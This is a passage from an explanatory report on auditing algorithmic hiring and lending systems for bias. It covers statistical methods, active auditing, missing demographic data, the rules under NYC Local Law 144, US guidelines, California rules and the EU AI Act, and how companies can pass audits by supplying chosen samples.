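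*Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) applied a related method to small demographic groups. Herlihy and colleagues estimated each group's rate using data from other groups as well, especially similar ones. The estimate for the six Hispanic women over 80, for example, also uses data from other Hispanic patients, other women and other patients over 80. Their model includes an effect for each characteristic and each combination, and shrinks those effects towards zero unless the data support them. They tested it on samples from about 74,000 hospital admissions, where they knew the true rates. It was much more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer, and its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower.

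Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) used partial pooling in *A Discrimination Report Card* to grade 97 of the employers in their experiment with fictitious applications. When they ignored industry, the data supported only three grades, which explained 19% of the variation in racial gaps. When they also used data from other employers in the same industry to estimate each employer's gap, the data supported four grades, which explained 47%. They expected the grades to put about 5% of pairs of employers in the wrong order.

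However, borrowing evidence from other jobs pulls a real outlier towards the average. This can hide the one job where people are treated badly, and may give a fair employer in an unfair industry a worse grade than it deserves. A tester should report each job's own result alongside the pooled estimate.

Pooled estimates also need margins of error. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) introduced a way to estimate the chance that a particular employer discriminates, using patterns across all the employers in an experiment. In data from Mexico City, the estimated chance of discrimination against men was at least 74% for an employer who called back one woman and no men. *Reasonable uncertainty* (Gu, Ignatiadis and Shaikh, 2025) found that allowing for sampling error lowered this minimum to 2%. For an employer who called back four women and no men, the minimum fell only from 97% to 88%. Pooling can strengthen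 moderate evidence about one employer, but a single callback is still very weak evidence.

### Choosing which cases to query

If an auditor can submit test cases to a model, it can also save effort by choosing them carefully. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, describe an active auditor that asks only questions whose answers it cannot already predict:

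1. List the possible patterns of difference in how the model treats the groups.
2. Draw one person at random from each group.
3. If every remaining pattern predicts the same comparison between these people, skip them.
4. Otherwise, ask the model's owner which of them the model favours, if any.
5. Discard every pattern that predicted the wrong answer, and return to step 2.
6. When the budget runs out, use one of the remaining patterns to estimate the gap.

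Suppose the auditor knows that a model approves everyone in group A but rejects group B applicants below some income, either $30,000 or $40,000. The auditor can find out which by asking about a group B applicant who earns $35,000, because the model would approve them only if the cutoff is $30,000. Asking about one who earns $60,000 would not help, because the model would approve them either way.

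Ajarra and Basu tested the method on models trained on COMPAS, German credit and student records. After 1,000 queries, its estimates were generally much more accurate than those from random queries. An auditor that tried to reconstruct the whole model sometimes did better, with almost no error when it succeeded. But reconstruction reveals far more of the model, which a vendor may want to keep secret.

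A dishonest vendor might alter some answers to hide a disparity. To limit this, a second version of the method queries the system on several similar cases and takes the most common answer. In a COMPAS experiment where the vendor could corrupt up to 40% of answers, the error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021.

The savings depend on the true pattern being on the auditor's list. Active auditing reduces only the number of queries to the model. It cannot supply missing repayment records or show how a recruiter would respond to the model's recommendation.

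### From evidence to action

Even after a sound test, an organisation has to decide what to do with an uncertain result. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose a framework called Statistical Actionability. It considers the size of the gap, the estimated probability that the true gap is large enough to matter, the width of the confidence interval, and the number of relevant cases in the smaller group. The amount of evidence it requires depends on the costs of acting and waiting. It then recommends one of four responses:

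- **Mitigate** if the evidence is strong, precise and based on enough cases.
- **Collect more data** if the gap may be important but there is too little evidence.
- **Monitor** if there is some cause for concern, but not enough to justify a correction or a special data collection.
- **Take no immediate action** if the evidence does not support any of these.

The 11-point gap from the first example would probably call for more data if each group had 100 people, but might justify mitigation if each had 400.

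Fan and Wang compared the framework with simpler rules in simulations where they knew which gaps were real:

| Rule | False alarms | Missed bias | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gap only | 37.4% | 16.1% | 1.195 |
| Confidence interval only | 22.7% | 44.8% | 1.624 |
| Practical threshold only | 29.4% | 30.1% | 1.395 |
| Always mitigate | 99.5% | 0.5% | 1.505 |
| Statistical Actionability | 3.7% | 4.8% | 0.966 |

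The framework's overall cost is 19% lower than that of the gap-only rule, a much smaller improvement than in its error rates. The framework avoids many errors by postponing the decision. The costs of the other four rules fit a formula in which 0.5 is added to the false alarm rate and twice the missed bias rate. That formula would give Statistical Actionability a cost of about 0.63, and the remaining third of its cost probably comes from collecting data and monitoring, which the simpler rules never recommend.

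A version with recalibrated thresholds came within 2% of the lowest achievable cost in four of five new simulated settings. In the fifth, where real bias was very rare, its cost was 54.5% above the minimum because it acted too late, compared with 27.8% above for the original thresholds.

In 38 audits of benchmark data, the gap-only rule recommended mitigation 32 times and the recalibrated framework eight times. The framework moved 20 of the other 24 cases to data collection and four to monitoring. Nobody knows how many of those 24 gaps were real, so the audits don't establish whether the framework was right to be more cautious. Fan and Wang have not tested it on systems in live use, and it does not account for distribution shift or faulty labels.

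While an organisation collects more data, the system may go on making decisions about people. If someone could lose their home or benefits because of a wrong decision, the organisation could suspend the system while it gathers evidence. Fan and Wang accept that rare but serious harms may call for precaution before the usual evidence is available.

### Missing demographic records

All these methods require the tester to know who belongs to which group. If only 40% of applicants report their race, as in the pymetrics data, a test that needs 320 people of known race per group requires 800 applicants per group. A larger sample does not correct the bias that arises if applicants who report their race differ from those who don't.

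The main alternative to self-report is imputation, which means estimating a person's group from other details, such as their surname and neighbourhood. Either approach can hide a disparity. Suppose two groups are the same size and have true selection rates of 50% and 39%:

| Source of group membership | Group A rate | Group B rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and accurate records | 50% | 39% | 0.78 |
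| Self-report | 50% | 49% | 0.98 |
| Imputation | 47.8% | 41.2% | 0.86 |

In the second row, 60% of the group B applicants whom the system selects report their group, but only 40% of those it rejects do. In group A, selected and rejected applicants are equally likely to report. In the third row, the imputation assigns 20% of each group to the other, which shrinks the measured gap.

Imputation can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose it labels applicants as Black mainly because they live in poor, mostly Black neighbourhoods, and a lender rejects poor applicants more often. The applicants labelled Black will then have a lower approval rate than Black applicants as a whole.

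Self-report is usually the better starting point because people know their own identity, but the form's options have to suit them. The pymetrics form used US racial categories for applicants around the world. Bommasani and colleagues did not impute the missing answers, and had no names from which to impute them. A tester can check for bias in self-report by following up with a random sample of people who did not answer, and can check imputation by comparing its results with the answers of people who did.

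Recording people's race, religion or disability threatens their privacy, because the records can leak or help a hostile employer or government single them out. Applicants may also reasonably doubt that an employer will use their answers only to test for fairness. Imputation does not avoid the privacy objection, since it assigns people a sensitive label without asking them.

But nobody can measure the disparity without the data. A reasonable compromise is to make answers voluntary, store them away from the people who make decisions, and release only totals, as Amsterdam did when it ran the journalists' tests itself. Even totals can expose people in small groups, though. If a table shows that the only Hispanic applicant over 60 for a job was rejected, anyone who knows that person learns the result. Hiding every group with fewer than ten people would prevent this, but it would have hidden eight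 of the 32 groups in the hospital sample.

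## What the law requires and who has the access to test

Few laws on automated decisions cover more than one or two layers of testing. This table compares four sets of rules:

| Rules | What to test | Who tests | How often | Level of aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | The output of a hiring or promotion tool | An independent auditor | Every year | One tool, often with jobs and employers pooled |
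| US Uniform Guidelines | The whole selection process, then its stages | The employer | Every year | Each job |
| California's employment rules | Nothing specific, but tests count as evidence in a dispute | The employer or vendor, if either chooses to | No set interval | Not specified |
| EU AI Act, mostly from December 2027 | The data and model, then live use | Mostly the vendor | Before launch, then continuously | One system, for its intended use |

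None of them requires anyone to follow the same applicant from one employer to the next, so systemic rejection falls outside all four.

### New York City's yearly audit

Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The audit does not have to cover age or disability. The employer publishes a summary and is responsible for making sure the audit happens, even if the vendor arranges it.

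The law covers only tools that assess people who have applied for a specific job. Software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply needs no audit, so much of the searching in the Barcelona hiring process would probably fall outside a law like this one.

An audit can combine records from many employers, even if they used the tool for different types of jobs. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed records or is using the tool for the first time. A bank could therefore start using a tool to hire analysts based on an audit that covered only warehouse jobs at other employers. Pooling records this way can hide adverse impact in individual positions, as the pymetrics records showed.

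The auditor may also leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Under that rule, an auditor in Barcelona could have left out non-binary candidates, who made up 0.06% of entries. If there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data instead. The city's only requirement for test data is an explanation of where it came from.

Local Law 144 does not require an employer to act on a bad result. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might be breaking other laws against discrimination.

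### Whether employers comply

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

These figures do not give a compliance rate. The law covers a tool only if the employer gives the tool's output enough weight, and Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that companies decide whether they are covered. An employer that has posted nothing may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell which explanation is right.

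In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's summary of the audit, the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17. The city had received only two complaints in two years.

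The small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers follow the law. The city asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, and an applicant whose employer never sent the required notice is unlikely to know either.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Adopting them should lead to more audits, but those could still pool data from different jobs.

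### The federal standard for each job

The Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, are closer to what layered testing needs. Under them, employers should check for adverse impact at least once a year, separately for each job. They should start with the total selection process and, if it shows adverse impact, examine each stage to find the cause.

If the total process passes, federal agencies do not usually expect the employer to examine each stage. This saves work but misses disparities at one stage that another stage offsets. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black employees had failed a written test at a higher rate than white employees, but the employer promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of white candidates overall. The Supreme Court ruled that the overall result was no defence against a claim by people the test had excluded.

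Federal enforcement has since weakened. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. The EEOC then moved to close complaints that relied on disparate impact alone. The Justice Department has also issued an opinion against the guidelines, and the EEOC plans to withdraw them, so employers now have little reason to expect a federal agency to check their ratios.

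But an executive order cannot repeal a statute. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote them into employment law in 1991. Applicants can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws. In practice, the order makes evidence harder to get, because an applicant sees only one rejection, while the EEOC can demand an employer's records for everyone who applied. A private claimant usually has to sue before a court will order the employer to hand over similar records.

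### California's rules and auditor bills

California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated decision systems without requiring a test. If an applicant brings a claim, however, evidence of testing or the lack of it is relevant, including the testing's quality, recency, scope and results, and what the employer did about those results. Employers must also keep the system's data for four years, and a vendor can count as the employer's agent.

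This gives an employer a reason to test the layer that a claim is likely to concern. A pooled audit would be a weak defense against a claim from an applicant rejected for a finance job. But the incentive works only if applicants bring claims, and most will never know how the software treated other people.

*California creates independent AI auditors* (Belsky, October 2026) describes two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, at the centre of a state effort to create independent oversight of AI systems used at work. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. A register could make it easier to find a competent auditor, but a registered auditor still needs access to the records.

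### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU AI Act treats most systems used in employment, credit, education and welfare as high-risk. It assigns most of the testing to the provider, meaning the company that develops the system, usually the vendor. Before launch, the provider must examine its training and test data for bias. The data must also reflect where and in what circumstances people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. After launch, the provider must monitor how the system performs. The deployer, meaning the organization that uses the system, must monitor its operation and keep the logs under its control for at least six months, a minimum too short to cover a three-year loan.

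These duties were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late.

The duties will apply to a system launched before the new date only if its design later changes significantly. A vendor could therefore launch a résumé screener in November 2027 and sell the same design for years without meeting the duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

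The amended Act allows providers to test high-risk systems in real conditions before launch, alone or with deployers, but does not require it. Such a test needs a plan and an authority's approval, and participants must give informed consent, except in law enforcement. A pilot like Amsterdam's would therefore need benefit applicants' consent. This requirement addresses part of the Participation Council's objection, but people who consent may differ from those who refuse, so the results may not hold for all applicants.

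The amendment also makes it easier to test for racial disparities. Deployers of high-risk systems may now use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religion, to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary. Previously the Act gave this permission only to providers. Deployers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough. They may not let other parties access the sensitive data, and they must delete it afterwards. An employer that records applicants' ethnicity under this rule therefore seems unable to send the records to its vendor, which makes comparisons across employers harder.

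An employer can also become the provider of a high-risk system by turning a general chatbot into a résumé screener. The original developer must then supply documentation, describe known limitations and give technical access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one.

### The draft standard on bias

The Act does not set a fairness measure or a limit. European standards bodies are writing the details in prEN 18283, which is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* describes a working draft that circulated in March. The draft opened for public comment in October 2026, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists an English version dated November.

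*Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes the main requirements for providers. A provider must identify the groups at risk, choose and justify a measure for each risk, and set its tolerances before testing. It records these choices in a "bias profile" for the authorities. The provider must show that the system is acceptable, so a lack of evidence does not count as a pass.

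Fixing the tolerance in advance prevents a company from moving it after seeing the result. But the provider still chooses the measure. The invented bank's strict cut-off would let it pass by choosing predictive parity, although its impact ratio is 0.67. The bank would have to justify that choice, but rejected applicants have no right to see the justification in advance.

The draft requires testing of the data and the system's output but only recommends testing of real-world outcomes. In Amsterdam, tests on Smart Check's output missed the reversal that appeared in the pilot.

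Napolitano notes that most high-risk systems also need no outside audit before launch, because the provider assesses its own compliance. This makes the standard more important. The European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes* explains that once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees must prove that the system does not meet them.

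The bias standard could be adopted quickly. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that skips the final vote if the public consultation goes well, and leaves comments from the consultation for the next version. But the first standard to support the Act, on quality management, still went to a formal vote, so the bias standard may too.

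### Who can run each test

A legal duty to test is of little use if the organisation that has the duty lacks the evidence.

| Layer | Vendor | Deployer | Regulator or researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and prediction target | Holds the training records and chose the label | Can check the label against its own goal, and may have supplied some records | Needs documents or data from the vendor |
| Model | Can run any test, including on the model's internals | Can usually submit test cases | Can submit cases if the system is open to the public |
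| Whole decision process | Sees scores, but rarely staff decisions | Holds the records and can run trials with staff | Can send fictitious applications, or request records |
| Live use | Sees changes in scores and applicants | Holds decisions, appeals and later outcomes | Relies on complaints and requests for records |
| Across contexts | Can compare its own customers | Sees only its own jobs and places | Can compare several vendors and deployers, if it can obtain their records |

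A New York employer is responsible for auditing a model it may not be able to inspect, and an EU vendor must monitor decisions that its customers record. The employer therefore needs a contract that gives it access to its vendor's evidence, and the EU vendor needs one that gives it access to its customers' records. Only a regulator or researcher with records from many employers and vendors can examine the whole market.

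Outsiders can find some disparities without the company's cooperation. The campaign group Global Witness studied who saw Facebook job advertisements that did not target either sex. In France, according to Napolitano, Facebook showed preschool teacher advertisements to women 93% of the time and mechanic advertisements 6% of the time. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France later ruled that the system discriminated. Meta rejected the French ruling and argued that its system aims to reach the people most interested.

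EU authorities will have stronger powers. They will be able to demand a provider's documentation and data sets and, if other tests are not enough, its source code. Equality bodies can obtain documents through these authorities and ask them to organise a test if the documents are insufficient. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024) is a guide for equality bodies.

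### Passing with a chosen sample

An audit can mislead even when the auditor is honest and the calculation is correct, because the audited company often supplies the data. Suppose a lender has 10,000 records and gives an auditor 1,000 of them:

| | Full records | Random sample | Sample chosen by the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A approved | 2,500 of 5,000 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 225 of 500 (45%) |
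| Group B approved | 1,500 of 5,000 (30%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 180 of 500 (36%) |
| Overall approval rate | 40% | 40% | 40.5% |
| Impact ratio | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Every record in the chosen sample is real. The groups have the right sizes, and the overall approval rate is almost unchanged, but the lender now passes the four-fifths rule.

An authority with the full records could detect this manipulation, because group B's approval rate in the sample is 6 points too high and chance would typically move it by only about 2. With 100 people per group, chance would typically move it by 4.6 points, so the same manipulation would be hard to distinguish from random variation.

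Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, tested how far a dishonest company could take this. They trained a model on each of seven data sets, all with impact ratios below 0.8, and used several methods to build samples that looked fairer. They then applied seven statistical tests. Most of these measure how far a sample is from the full data and flag it if it is further away than 95% of random samples of the same size. The table shows the highest ratio that any method reached without failing a single test:

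| Data set | True impact ratio | Sample of 10% | Sample of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 1994 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Income, newer census data | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Moving home | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Bank account fraud (simulated) | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

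The manipulated samples reached 0.8 in three of the seven data sets. In two of these, the true ratio was already close to 0.8, so small changes were enough. In the third, the bank fraud data, the outcome occurred in only about 1% of cases, so changing a few cases had a large effect on the ratio.

Methods that altered people's details were easy to detect. The methods hardest to detect mostly gave more weight to some real records or replaced records with other real ones. Using several tests together helped, because some methods that passed one kind of test failed another. In every data set, doubling the sample also reduced how much a company could hide, and Lafargue and colleagues consider sample size the most effective defence in practice.

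The experiment gave the dishonest company some advantages. It knew which tests the authority would use, and it could draw 100 samples from each manipulated version and keep the best. The tests can also wrongly flag honest companies. If failing any one of seven tests counts as cheating, and each test wrongly flags 5% of honest samples, about 30% of honest companies would be flagged if the tests were independent. The tests overlap, so the real share is probably lower, but a failed test should lead to an inspection before an accusation of fraud.

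When outcomes are rare, a company may not need a special method to get a favorable sample if it can redraw random samples until it likes the result. Suppose a random sample contains 20 approvals from two groups of equal size, and the true ratio of their approval rates is 0.35. By chance alone, about one such sample in 20 would have a ratio above 0.8.

The simplest defence against a manipulated sample is for the auditor to draw it. The paper's tests can also detect manipulation, but they all compare the sample with the full data, and an authority that has the full data can calculate the true impact ratio directly. The tests are therefore mainly useful for showing that a company misled its auditor. New York City's rules provide neither defence. An employer can limit an audit to one region or period as long as the summary gives the source of the data, and the city says only that the audit should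 explain why.

### The case for mandatory access, and the objections

The case for mandatory access is that companies otherwise control the evidence about themselves. A company that expects a bad result can refuse to cooperate, choose a favourable sample or pool results across jobs. Voluntary research has a similar weakness, because vendors that refuse to take part may have worse results than those that agree. The pymetrics study, for example, was possible because one vendor agreed to share its records.

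Cost is a reasonable objection, especially for small companies. When the EU amended its Act, one reason it gave was that the burden was heavier than expected, and it simplified some paperwork for smaller firms. But costs differ greatly between layers. A vendor that already records each job and recommendation can cheaply calculate a separate ratio for every job if it knows applicants' groups. Trials with staff and checks on rejected applicants cost much more. A regulator could require the cheap calculation for every job with enough applicants, and require the expensive tests only for systems that fail it or could do serious harm.

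Companies also worry about trade secrets. A competitor could copy a model, and applicants who learned how it worked could tailor their answers to it. These risks are a good reason not to publish the model, but a weaker reason to stop a regulator from examining it in confidence. Many tests, including impact ratios and matched pairs, do not require looking inside the model. The agreement behind the pymetrics study, which protected confidential information without giving the vendor a veto, is one workable compromise.

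Privacy is the hardest objection to answer. Comparing systemic rejection between groups would require a database that links each person's applications across employers to their race, age or disability. Having companies run the regulator's calculations themselves and send back only totals, as Amsterdam did, would be safer. But the regulator then has to trust that each company used all its records, which brings back the problem of chosen samples. Inspectors could reduce that risk by picking a few hundred applicants at random and checking on the company's premises that the calculation included them and recorded their results correctly. They would see some personal data, but far less than a central database would hold.
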